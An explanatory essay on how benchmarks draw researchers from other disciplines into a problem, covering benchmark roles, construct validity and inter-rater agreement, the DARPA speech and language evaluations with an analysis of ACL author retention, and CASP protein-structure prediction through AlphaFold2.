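# How benchmarks bring new disciplines into a research problem, and what this means for alignment benchmarks

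## What a benchmark is and what it means for one to recruit a discipline

A benchmark is a task, a set of test material and a scoring rule that a research community shares to compare methods. In the 1960s and 1970s, computer buyers used benchmarks to choose between machines by running the same programs on each, as Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) recount in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. AI researchers adapted the idea to compare algorithms. From the late 1980s DARPA, the research agency of the US military, spread the common task method, in which several groups work on the same data and are scored on the same measure. Meteorologists, legal scholars and sociologists now have their own benchmarks.

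Benchmarks can change who works on a problem. Some have drawn outside researchers into a field's central question, while others have attracted no outsiders or have driven out a discipline that was already there. To tell these outcomes apart, we need a fairly exact idea of what a benchmark consists of and what it means for a discipline to join work on a problem.

### The parts of a benchmark, and the kinds

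*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) analyzes a small example, MNIST, a benchmark from the 1990s for reading handwritten digits. The task is to identify the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small greyscale image. The data are images labeled with the right answers. Researchers build their programs on one portion, the training set, and test them on another, the evaluation set. The scoring rule is accuracy, the share of evaluation images a program gets right, and a public leaderboard ranks the programs by score. The best ones now reach about 99.87%, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, and researchers regard the benchmark as solved.

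Many benchmarks also have an organiser. Raji and colleagues describe the classic arrangement, in which competitors enrol, use the same training data and send their programs to a referee for scoring. If the referee keeps the test answers hidden, nobody can tune a program to them. An organiser also picks the task, sets the deadline and answers questions, which matters a lot to a newcomer with no colleague nearby to ask.

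MNIST is a standing dataset, which anyone can download and try alone at any time. A shared task is a benchmark run as an event, with organisers, a deadline, hidden test material and a meeting where the teams compare results. Shared tasks are common in language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (Parra Escartín, Lynn and colleagues, 2021) counts 67 of them at three of the field's conferences in 2020. A prize offers money, either to whoever first reaches a stated goal or to the best entry by a certain date. In a tournament the entries play against each other, so an entry's score depends on its opponents.

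People use these terms loosely, and the kinds overlap. A shared task may carry prize money, and its data often remain in use afterwards as a standing dataset. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) reserves "benchmark" for a set of test cases that cover different aspects of an ability, and uses "milestone challenge" for a single, narrowly defined problem. Prizes for reaching a goal are usually milestone challenges, and work on such a challenge may stop once somebody meets it.

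### What counts as recruitment

A benchmark recruits a discipline when researchers trained in that discipline start working on the problem because of the benchmark and continue after the event. This strict definition excludes several things an organiser might be tempted to count.

A benchmark can become widely known without recruiting a discipline. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein-structure models that had far outperformed earlier methods at a contest called CASP. Many people presumably first heard of CASP when the prize was announced, but that doesn't mean they started working on protein structure.

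One-off entries are harder to dismiss as evidence of recruitment, because the entrants did some work. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, entrants predicted how the lives of American teenagers would turn out, including their school grades, and submitted 160 models. To tell whether the contest recruited anyone, we would also need to know who built the models, what those people had trained in, and what they were working on a couple of years later.

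A field can also borrow from a discipline without taking in any of its people. Datasets for classifying irises and mushrooms have long been popular in machine learning. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who observed that "legions" of researchers had sought the best classifier for them with no apparent effect on botany or mycology. A field can borrow a profession's judgement in a similar way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a procedure in which senior experts look at a model's answers and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small in-house team turns the transcripts into written standards and refines them on examples until a range of outside experts can apply them consistently. Automated judges then use the standards to grade answers in bulk. If this works, the benchmark embodies the profession's standards with little further involvement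 from its members.

Paying experts to contribute to a benchmark is a related case. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) used annotation vendors (firms that supply people to write and grade test material) to find and vet experts in fields from accounting to healthcare. Of these experts, 49 helped write the grading criteria, and they had about ten years' professional experience on average. Some of them may have gone on working on AI evaluation, but a contract alone isn't evidence that they did.

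The hardest part of the definition to check is the word "because". A physicist who enters a biology contest may have been moving into biology anyway, perhaps because grants were available.

### Four roles for a newcomer

A solver produces answers, or programs that produce answers. An item writer writes the test items, a judge grades answers, and a definer decides what the benchmark should measure. With MNIST, the solvers write programs that read digits, the item writers collected and labeled the digits, and the definers were whoever chose isolated digits as the task. MNIST doesn't need a judge because a program's answers can be checked against the labels. Essays and advice have no such answer key, so a judge has to grade them, usually with a rubric (a written list of criteria).

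The role matters because a benchmark can admit a discipline to one role and shut it out of another. Suppose a benchmark on moral advice invites philosophers to compete at writing the best answers, but the organisers, all engineers, have already decided that the best answer is the one most users like. The philosophers can take part as solvers. Many of them would want to argue about whether popular approval makes advice good, but their arguments can't affect the score.

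The nearest figures, which cover machine learning in general, suggest that experts are rarely definers. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers and coded what the experts in them did. In 84 instances the experts supplied data or acted as informants, who explain how something works when a developer asks. In 4 they were designers, with an active say in what the system should do, and in 4 they helped to formulate the problem. The review covered only papers with phrases like "domain expert" in the title, so definers were rare even in research that emphasizes expertise. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022), in *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, interviewed 68 AI developers building for low-resource settings and found that the developers treated domain experts as data collectors, then blamed poor data on the experts' work habits.

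Domain experts can serve as definers, item writers and judges within one project. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes a benchmark for Russian-language models, set up panels of professionals in each subject. The most expert members devised the structure of the tasks, worked out what made one harder than another and wrote the prompts. A wider group of experts graded more than 50,000 model outputs without knowing which model had produced them.

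People offered the definer's role may not be able to fill it, though. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, report on 12 weeks that one of them spent inside a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on teaching. The university's teaching consultants supplied model conversations, reviewed the chatbot's outputs and helped write the criteria. They tired of the repetitive tasks, struggled to design evaluation criteria when the developers asked them to because they knew too little about AI, and had misgivings about their knowledge being used as training data. They took part because they trusted the institution, shared the project's mission and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. The study covers only one team, but the obstacles seem likely to arise elsewhere.

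One remedy is to divide the work among specialists. According to *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution* (2026), writing a benchmark takes a domain expert, a machine learning engineer, a statistician and a software developer, and only the domain expert has the authority to define "correct". *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that hard benchmark items need writers who know both the domain and how capable models fail, and that experts may disagree about the right answer until several of them have discussed it.

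### What the score measures

A definer defines a construct, which is the quality the testers want to measure, such as honesty or skill at recognising objects. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct and not something else.

A program's score on a benchmark can misrepresent the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. On ImageNet, a benchmark for naming what is in a photograph, a program gets five guesses and is marked right if one of them matches the official label. Freiesleben and Zezulka imagine a photograph of a dog on a street with the label "miniature schnauzer". A program that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full marks, while one that guesses two other kinds of schnauzer, a mailbox, a street sign and an Irish terrier gets none. *Targeting the Benchmark* (Schlangen, 2020) describes a worse case, in which programs did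 competitively on an early dataset of questions about pictures without access to the pictures, so their scores can't have reflected an ability to see.

A benchmark's validity also depends on the claim it is used to support. When researchers built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure, models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their ranking stayed nearly the same. ImageNet is therefore decent evidence about which of two methods is better, but much weaker evidence about how well machines recognise objects in general.

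Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend and value. Its benchmarks have to measure constructs such as honesty, harmlessness or support for a user's autonomy, and people disagree about what these words mean. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, about 8% of them on alignment. Most of the benchmark papers defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and the reviewers note that this is often true of alignment. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

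Other disciplines have the most obvious claim to a place here. Schlangen thinks it is hard even to name the ability behind a language task without terms from a theory of language, and recommends reconnecting with linguistics and psychology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, take a procedure from political science that separates turning a vague concept into an explicit definition from building the instrument that measures it. In their example, text that demeans social groups, people first choose the groups, settle on a definition, list observable signs, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and decide how the signs add up to a measurement. They then choose annotators, write guidelines and count the signs in a system's output. A sociolinguist could be a definer in the first step or a judge in the second. Wallach and colleagues argue that separating the steps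 lets people who can't read code take part in the argument over what the concept means, which is otherwise hidden in the design of the instrument.

### Whether the judges agree

When people grade answers, someone has to check that they grade alike. Inter-rater agreement measures how often independent judges give the same verdict, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two judges sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

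| | Judge A: statement | Judge A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Judge B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, or 70% of the items. Now suppose that each had labelled at random, keeping to the same totals. Both would say "statement" 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the time and "request" 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the time, so they would agree on 54% by luck. The usual correction, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved:

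κ = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 70% is rather modest. Correcting for chance matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. If 95% of a chatbot's answers are harmless, two judges who label at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of them, so a pair who report 90% agreement have done slightly worse than chance.

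Specialists don't always agree closely either. Bean and colleagues had 46 of their papers reviewed twice, and average agreement was 0.52 on a related coefficient. Low agreement can mean careless judges or a bad rubric, but Schlangen also points to work showing that people can disagree about whether one sentence follows from another without either being at fault. Even when agreement is high, Artstein and Poesio warn, two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong, which is a reason to ask where the judges trained as well as how often they agree.

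### Two halves of one question

When do benchmarks bring outsiders into a field, and when do they narrow or distort it? A benchmark narrows a field when the field loses questions, methods or whole disciplines because work on them earns no credit on the benchmark. The same benchmark can do both, because a fixed task and scoring method let outsiders start without first learning the field's theory and disputes, but people whose work doesn't improve the score get no credit for it.

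Both effects appear in a 2017 survey of people in language processing by Parra Escartín and colleagues, who analysed 167 responses, 65 of them from people who had organised a shared task. Respondents with good experiences wrote about belonging to a community, and some valued the steep learning curve as a way into a new topic. The few who had pulled out of a task mentioned high barriers to entry, thin documentation, data that were hard to get and more work than they had expected. As for narrowing, 66% said they tended to tune their systems to the scoring rule rather than to real use, and 81% thought well-resourced groups had an unfair advantage. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, collects similar complaints about researchers treating AI as a "sport". Showing that benchmarks turn a field into a monoculture, which is a stronger claim, would take evidence over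 many years.

The survey also offers weak evidence of recruitment. Of the 138 respondents who had taken part in a shared task, 80% had done so at least twice, and 34% five times or more. But the questionnaire went out on mailing lists and social media, where someone who had tried one task and left the field was unlikely to see it. It also measured disciplinary variety by the tasks people had entered, so it doesn't show how many of the repeat participants came from other disciplines.

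## Measuring whether newcomers came and stayed: speech and language research

Publication records are better than surveys for finding out who has left a field, because people who stop publishing no longer appear in the records. Speech and language research has unusually useful records. DARPA began paying for scored tests in this area in the late 1980s, and speech engineers were soon publishing alongside language researchers. About a third of the most productive newcomers from speech stayed, although it's hard to tell how much the benchmarks influenced this.

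### How the scored tests began

In 1969 John Pierce, a Bell Labs executive, published a letter attacking research on speech recognition. He objected largely to its methods. He said researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from them. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," he wrote. A committee he chaired had published a politer but equally damaging report on machine translation in 1966.

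According to the linguist Mark Liberman's lecture slides, *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* (2015), DARPA began funding a speech project in 1972, regarded it as a failure and stopped funding it after three years. Liberman says the US funded no research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986.

In 1985 DARPA considered starting again. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) credits the idea of a scored competition to Allen Sears, a program manager with a small budget. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who was on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency. Both men probably contributed. Koch and Peterson say that Wayne took up Sears's idea and organised the first contest, and DARPA's *Speech Recognition* (1987), the proceedings of a workshop held that March, lists a Commander Sears as program manager.

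Under the proposal, research groups would build programs to transcribe unseen recordings, and the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), which had no stake in the outcome, would oversee the scoring. Every group had to explain its methods to DARPA and the other groups when the results came out. According to Koch and Peterson, the winner would get the grant. The scheme addressed Pierce's criticism fairly directly, since funders could check scores instead of trusting promises, and other groups could learn from methods that had worked.

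The 1987 contest set a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon University against a hidden Markov model from the company BBN. A rule-based system recognises speech using hand-written rules about how sounds make up words. A hidden Markov model treats speech as the output of a chain of unseen states. It uses recordings to estimate how likely each state is to produce a given sound and to lead to the next state, then picks the words most likely to have produced a new recording. Koch and Peterson report that the hidden Markov model won narrowly, to general surprise, and won decisively the following year, when DARPA invited five more teams. The results helped to push aside the theory-minded linguists who had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

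Pallett's official notes on the tests, *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, record that in March 1987 BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, using a system adapted to each speaker's voice. Carnegie Mellon reported about a month later on a different 100 sentences, from ten speakers, using a system meant to work for anybody. Recognizing any speaker is harder, so the March scores are weak evidence on whether rules or statistics worked better. For June 1988, Pallett's office chose a single set of 300 sentences from 12 speakers for both kinds of system so that they could be compared, which makes the 1988 result more trustworthy.

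Scoring also took some work, because the sites' programs didn't all write words the same way. Carnegie Mellon's program sometimes wrote "CITRUS-1" for one pronunciation of "citrus", and BBN's wrote "San Diego" as two words where the official word list had one. Pallett and colleagues at the Bureau fixed a standard way of writing each word and gave every site the same scoring program, which lined up a system's output with the correct text and counted the words the system had substituted, left out or added. A group that joined later could use both without negotiating them.

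### Why groups joined without DARPA's money

Liberman's first explanation for why the method worked is funding. DARPA could start paying because the claims were checkable, and could keep paying because it saw the error rates fall. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, go further and say that no other sort of program could have won funding in America at the time. Automatic scoring also changed how researchers worked. They had complained that two tests a year were like being back in first grade, but once they had the scoring software, they began testing themselves every hour.

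Liberman describes a culture in which groups shared methods and results on the same data. This made taking part so valuable in itself that "many research groups joined without funding". A group that joined got training data it couldn't easily have collected, a way to measure how good its system was, and a look at how its rivals had done better.

There is some independent evidence that such groups existed. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1994) covers tests from late 1993, when DARPA was using its older name, ARPA. Besides the agency's contractors, the paper mentions "volunteers", including groups from Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The task had also spread within the United States. Bell Labs, where Pierce had worked, isn't among the organisations listed at the March 1987 workshop, but by February 1989 its researchers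 were trying hidden Markov models on DARPA's task (*Some Preliminary Results on Speaker Independent Recognition*, 1989).

Someone other than DARPA was still paying the volunteers' salaries. A bigger problem is that most of them were probably speech researchers already. Liberman's account explains well how a benchmark spread among speech laboratories, but it doesn't show that anyone came in from another discipline.

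The spread of evaluation has the same limitation. Liberman counted 34 presentations at a 1983 conference on applied language processing, none of which used a published dataset or a formal measure of success. At the main computational linguistics conference in 2010, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods. This was a large change in how people worked, but it could have happened without anyone changing fields, so finding out who moved required tracking individual researchers.

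### Following the authors

*Towards a Computational History of the ACL* (Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland, 2012), presented at a history workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, measures whether newcomers to the field came and stayed. It uses the Association's archive, which held around 13,000 papers by about 11,000 authors. Anderson, Jurafsky and McFarland limited the study to 1980 through 2008, leaving out earlier years because papers were sparse.

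They began by working out what each paper was about. A topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, produced 100 candidate topics and estimated how much of each paper came from each topic. Two senior researchers named the topics and threw out 27 that were only lists of pronouns, suffixes and the like, leaving 73. A paper belonged to a topic if at least a tenth of it came from that topic, and most papers belonged to one or two. Authors were assigned the topics of their papers, so their topics could change from year to year.

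To divide the history into periods, Anderson and colleagues made a table for each year showing how many people had published in each pair of topics. The 1985 table, for example, shows how many people wrote on both parsing and dialogue that year. They measured how closely each year's table correlated with every other year's and grouped similar years together. This gave four periods: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008. The years from 1995 to 2001 didn't closely resemble each other or any other years, and Anderson and colleagues treat them as a transition.

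The 1989–1994 period coincides with a cluster of government evaluations, although the program had no information about DARPA. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs read texts and filled in templates about the events described, and a group could attend only if it took part in the test. In the Air Travel Information System evaluations, held every year from 1990 to 1994, people asked a computer aloud about flights and fares. DARPA also ran workshops from 1989 to 1994 to bring speech and language researchers together, and strongly encouraged its grantees to attend.

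For movement between topics, the authors compared successive three-year windows, since single years were too noisy. The flow from topic A to topic B is the number of people who published on A in one window and on B in the next. They grouped topics whose inflows and outflows had similar histories, which produced nine clusters, and took the flow between two clusters as the average over all pairs of topics:

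flow(C₁, C₂) = (sum of the flows from each topic in C₁ to each topic in C₂) / (number of topics in C₁ × number in C₂)

If one cluster has three topics, another has two, and the flows between the six pairs add up to 12, then the flow between the clusters is 2, the average across the pairs. The measure is rather crude, because it counts someone who worked on two topics all along as having moved from each to the other. Anderson and colleagues also deliberately didn't adjust for the size of a topic, because they wanted large movements of people to look large.

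The flows show people moving into the government-sponsored topics around 1989, and those topics dominating by the early 1990s. Some people who had worked on the Message Understanding Conferences then moved to evaluation methods and statistical techniques, and others moved to named entity recognition, which is finding the names of people, places and organisations in text. By the 2000s statistical methods were central to the whole field. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the evaluations bridged the older linguistic topics and the modern statistical ones.

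### How many stayed

Retention is the share of people active in one period who are still active in the next. Anderson and colleagues used a related measure, the Jaccard overlap. They took two adjacent three-year windows and divided the number of people who published in both by the number who published in either. They included only authors with at least 10 papers, to remove most one-time authors, and report a similar trend with any other threshold or with none.

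The overlap was fairly low through most of the 1980s and jumped during the government evaluations. It fell when they ended but settled above its earlier level. From 2002 it climbed to the highest values in the series.

To see who was behind the fall, Anderson and colleagues looked at the 50 most prolific authors whose first paper in the archive dates from 1989, all with more than eight papers. Of these, 25 were speech recognition researchers, and 16 of those 25 never published at the Association's conferences again after the evaluations ended. The other 9 (36%) stayed, mostly by shifting their work from speech towards language.

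Those nine people are about the best evidence of recruitment in the study, because they came from a neighbouring field, arrived with the evaluations and stayed afterwards. In their conclusion, Anderson and colleagues describe the speech scientists who remained as "a large percentage", which is generous, since nearly two thirds left. The sample is also small. Even if the 25 were a random sample of speech researchers, 9 out of 25 would be compatible with a true rate of about 20% to 55%, and they weren't a random sample, because they were the most prolific. Researchers who came for one workshop and wrote one paper aren't counted, and presumably a smaller share of them stayed. The paper also doesn't report how many of the other 25 newcomers stayed, so we can't tell whether 36% was unusual for people who joined that year.

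The archive also complicates the count because it includes papers from DARPA's workshops, such as the report on the 1993 tests, as well as from the Association's own conferences. A speech researcher with a DARPA grant could have entered the archive in 1989 by presenting at a workshop for grantees and disappeared from it after 1994, when the workshops stopped, while doing much the same work throughout. Some of the 16 who "left" may never really have joined, and may just have kept publishing at speech conferences.

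### Why newcomers need their own count

The overlap measure has a flaw that matters a great deal to anyone hoping to recruit. Take an invented field in which 200 people publish in an earlier period and 250 in a later one, with 90 people in both. The number who published in either period is 200 + 250 − 90 = 360, so

overlap = 90 / 360 = 0.25

Now suppose the field becomes popular and 400 people publish in the later period, including the same 90. The overlap falls to 90 / 510, or about 0.18, although 45% of the original 200 stayed in both cases. It falls because more new people arrived, which is what the organiser wanted. The measure can also rise for a bad reason. If only 120 people published in the later period, still including those 90, the overlap would be 90 / 230, or about 0.39, because only 30 newcomers arrived.

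As the example shows, dividing by the number of authors doesn't fully keep the field's growth from biasing the trend, although Anderson and colleagues write that it does. The error probably doesn't undermine their main finding, since an influx of people pushes the overlap down and they found that it went up. But it makes the size of the jump hard to interpret.

Using plain retention, the 45%, fixes the problem with growth but still doesn't tell us about newcomers. Suppose that 50 of the original 200 were newcomers from another discipline and 150 were established in the field. The same 90 returners could be made up in very different ways:

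| | Active in the earlier period | Returned, if newcomers mostly left | Returned, if newcomers mostly stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established authors | 150 | 85 (57%) | 60 (40%) |
| Newcomers | 50 | 5 (10%) | 30 (60%) |
| Everyone | 200 | 90 (45%) | 90 (45%) |

An organiser who looked only at the bottom row could not tell a benchmark that recruited a discipline from one that attracted it only briefly. Organisers have to measure retention separately, as the share of one period's newcomers who are still active in the next. The count of 1989 entrants is close to this measure, so those 25 people are more informative than the curve for thousands of authors. The 10-paper threshold makes the curve less useful for measuring retention, because people who leave quickly seldom write 10 papers.

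### The benchmark or the money?

Even if the evaluations brought speech researchers in and some of them stayed, the benchmark may not have been the cause, because several other things changed at about the same time.

Money is the obvious alternative explanation. Anderson and colleagues themselves attribute the jump in retention to a "strong external funding incentive". DARPA's grantees were under pressure to attend the workshops, and the Message Understanding Conferences were closed to groups that didn't enter the test. Shared data matters too. Church and Mercer (1993) say that collections of recordings helped to turn the speech community towards statistical methods, and they name DARPA's collection alongside others. One of those others, a set of spoken digits from Texas Instruments, dates from 1984, before DARPA's contests began. Computers were also getting faster. Hidden Markov models had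 existed since the 1960s, but Koch and Peterson explain that researchers had lacked enough computing power or digital data to make good use of them. A researcher who arrived in 1989 might have come because the methods had started to work.

The organisers describe the benchmark as one of several causes. Liberman and Wayne later wrote a history of the programs. Its summary, published by AAAI, the main American society for AI research, credits clear numerical goals, strong funding over several years, the common task method, larger datasets and growing computing power.

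The main evaluations and the DARPA workshops wound down at around the same time, so the speech researchers may have left because the tests ended or because the money did. Overlap stayed above its earlier level after 1994, which is better evidence of a lasting effect, though Anderson and colleagues allow that this may have come from the wider range of topics and methods by then, and not from the newcomers who stayed. They suspect that money also explains the later rise from 2002, when industry was taking more interest in the field.

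The volunteers of 1993 offer the best existing way to separate the benchmark's effect from that of DARPA's money, because they had the same task, data and meeting as the contractors but without the money. Someone could use the participant lists to find out what each person had worked on before and who was still working on spoken language in 1999. If the volunteers stayed as often as the contractors, DARPA's money probably wasn't what kept people in the field. The comparison would be imperfect, since volunteers are likely to be keener than people who are paid to come. A funder starting today could make a better comparison by tracking applicants who narrowly won a grant and applicants who narrowly missed one but were still free to enter the benchmark.

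That would measure the effect of money among people who already have a benchmark. Measuring the effect of the benchmark requires comparing problems with similar funding and data, only some of which have a scored test. Liberman mentions a partial example, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which the US National Institutes of Health organised in 2004. It shared its data openly but had no common measure of success and no workshops focused on comparing results. Counting the outsiders who used the data would be interesting, but brain imaging and speech differ in so many ways that this one comparison wouldn't settle much.

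A cleaner design would start with about a dozen problems in one field, provide funding and data for all of them, and randomly choose which also get a scored test and a meeting. Faster computers would then help both groups equally. Researchers would compare how many people from other disciplines start on each problem and are still working on it some years after the funding ends. I know of no funder that has done this, and most organisers will have only one benchmark to learn from.

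### What to record from the start

An organiser with a single benchmark can still collect the information missing for 1989. Most of it is easy to ask for at registration but very hard to reconstruct later.

- What each person trained in, and what they published or worked on in the three years before they signed up. Without this nobody can say who was a newcomer.
- Whether they were already planning to work on the problem, and how they heard about the benchmark.
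- Who is paying for their time, and whether they had the data and computing they needed before they joined.
- Their role: solver, item writer, judge or definer.
- The people who registered and never submitted anything, and those who applied for money and didn't get it. They are the nearest thing to a comparison group.
- Who is still working on the problem one, three and five years later, with newcomers and established researchers counted separately. The search should cover journals and conferences outside the organiser's own, and at least one check should come after the funding has ended. Newcomers who first appear years later need counting too, since in protein structure the most important outsiders took more than two decades to arrive.
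- Where the people who left went, and why. A speech engineer who goes back to speech with a new interest in grammar is a different kind of loss from one who found the task pointless.

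## Stating a problem so that outsiders can start: protein and RNA structure

The outsiders who changed protein structure prediction arrived 24 years after its benchmark began. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence, the order of its amino acids, quite cheaply, but finding its shape by experiment can take months or years. Every two years since 1994, the organisers of CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, have tested how well computers can predict the shape from the sequence. A later series of contests on RNA, a related molecule, drew far more newcomers far more quickly.

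### How CASP works

CASP relies on experimenters who have solved a structure, or are about to, and who agree to keep it secret for a few months. The organisers release the sequence, entrants send in predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental result. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), who run the contest, explain in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* that entrants can't see the structures and assessors don't know who made the models. In 2018, automatic programs had 72 hours for each protein. Other entrants had three weeks, which left time to improve a model by hand, though few still did.

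This arrangement separates the roles unusually clearly. Experimenters supply the problems, entrants solve them, assessors judge the solutions, and organisers define what counts as a good prediction. A newcomer can enter without being able to do any of the other jobs.

The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the predicted chain over the real one and counts how many amino acids are close to their true positions, using one carbon atom to mark each. It does this at four distances: 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbours in the chain are about 3.8 apart.) The score is the average of the four percentages:

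GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 40% of a model's amino acids are within 1 ångström, 60% within 2, 80% within 4 and all of them within 8, the model scores 70. By Kryshtafovych and colleagues' rule of thumb, a random model scores between 20 and 30, a model above 50 has the right overall fold, and one above about 75 has many of the atomic details right. A model with a good score can still have a bad error in a small area, such as the pocket where a drug would bind.

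Stated this way, the problem looks like many others in machine learning. The input is a string of letters, the output is a list of coordinates, and a formula scores the output. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, provides solved structures for training. Someone who has never purified a protein can work on the problem because experimenters have already done the laboratory work for both the training examples and the test.

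Newcomers with unusual methods still faced some obstacles. Mohammed AlQuraishi, an academic who had built a neural network for the task, first entered CASP in 2018. He recalls in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018) that CASP's software rejected all his raw predictions because some of the angles in the chain were physically impossible. He had to run them through a standard modelling program, which got most of them accepted but also changed their accuracy.

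### Ten flat years and a slow recovery

Scores started very low and rose quickly in the first few rounds. AlQuraishi estimates that they then stayed almost flat for about ten years on the hardest proteins, those with no similar solved structure to copy from. Throughout this period, CASP had a clear task, a fair test and a regular meeting.

Progress came from a different kind of data. Related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they are probably touching in the folded shape, since a change in one would require a compensating change in the other. Researchers had struggled to use this signal for about 25 years because if position A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also tend to change together, even when they are far apart. Newer statistical methods considered all the pairs at once, so they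 could separate direct contacts from indirect ones.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues show the effect on one measure, the share of the most confidently predicted contacts that were correct. For years this share had stayed at or slightly above 20%. It rose a little in 2014, at CASP11, and reached 47% in 2016, at CASP12. In 2018 it reached 70%, because several groups had begun to treat the table of contacts as an image and to use the kind of neural networks that recognise photographs.

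The organisers and AlQuraishi disagree somewhat about how much the finished models had improved before 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues see very limited overall progress in most of the preceding rounds. AlQuraishi thinks the gain between 2014 and 2016 was about as large as the one DeepMind later made, but attracted few headlines because academics made it. Their different measures may explain much of the disagreement. AlQuraishi averaged the leading groups' scores on the hardest proteins, while the organisers drew trends through the best models for proteins of every difficulty. On either account, academic groups had found the main source of information before DeepMind entered.

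### DeepMind's two entries

DeepMind, Google's AI research company, entered CASP for the first time in 2018. According to AlQuraishi, the DeepMind team had about ten researchers, most of them specialists in machine learning. Their program, AlphaFold, came first on the hardest proteins and made about as much progress in one round as would normally take two.

AlphaFold used the same evolutionary signal as the academic methods. Instead of predicting only whether two amino acids touched, it predicted how likely they were to be at each of a range of distances. Jinbo Xu, an academic, had independently made the same move from contacts to distances and published a preprint a few weeks before the results. Xu's method kept only the most likely distance for each pair, whereas DeepMind used all the probabilities to build a smooth scoring function for possible shapes, with the lowest score marking the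 predicted shape. DeepMind also borrowed a correction from earlier work on protein energies. The team had started with a more conventional assembly method, but found halfway through the contest that adjusting the shape step by step to lower its score worked well enough.

AlQuraishi guesses that about half of the improvement came from these ideas and half from very good engineering. He says many of his colleagues feared at first that DeepMind had had a brilliant insight they had all missed. They were relieved to find that the ideas were familiar, and some then played down the result by crediting it to the company's resources. Younger researchers wondered whether to leave the field. AlQuraishi called the result an indictment of academic science, and was even harsher about drug companies, which had far more to gain from a solution but had hardly worked on the problem.

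In 2020 DeepMind returned with a redesigned program, AlphaFold2, which had a median score of 92.4. AlQuraishi (2020), in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, says he hadn't expected scores above 90 for most proteins until the end of the decade. AlphaFold2 made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, including some for which the next best model was close to random. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains. AlQuraishi agreed, but noted that predicting a protein's final shape doesn't explain how it folds into that shape.

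DeepMind nearly meets the strict definition of recruitment. Its researchers came largely from another discipline, returned after their first contest and kept working on the problem. The evidence that they came because of CASP is weaker. AlQuraishi reports that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, said the company likes well-defined problems with clear objectives and metrics, and protein structure had a leaderboard every two years. CASP was plausibly part of the attraction, but DeepMind would also have wanted to solve a famous problem in biology.

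The number of groups taking part in CASP didn't collapse after the newcomers arrived. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted 98 research groups from 21 countries in 2018, and the organisers counted 110 from 22 countries in 2024. Some established researchers may still have been driven out, since these totals could hide a lot of turnover, particularly as CASP had added new kinds of problem by 2024. AlQuraishi wrote in 2020 that the core field had been "blown to pieces" and advised academics to publish between rounds so as not to be overshadowed. The totals do suggest that a major success, publicised worldwide, brought in only a modest number of extra groups, if any.

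### What the benchmark contributed

CASP's basic design was in place for 24 years before DeepMind entered, so that design alone can't explain the timing. Over those years, the archive of solved structures had grown, partly through publicly funded programmes to determine them. Sequencing had produced many more sequences of related proteins to compare, and academic groups had learned to infer from them which parts of a protein are in contact when it folds. Neural networks had also become much better at handling images. AlQuraishi writes that by the late 2010s the hard parts of the problem were almost entirely machine learning.

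DeepMind's resources mattered too. Training AlphaFold2 took about 128 of Google's specialised processors for several weeks, a lot by academic standards. AlQuraishi considers the particular people and how they worked more important. They were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, all pursuing one result, whereas students in a university laboratory leave every few years and each need their own publication.

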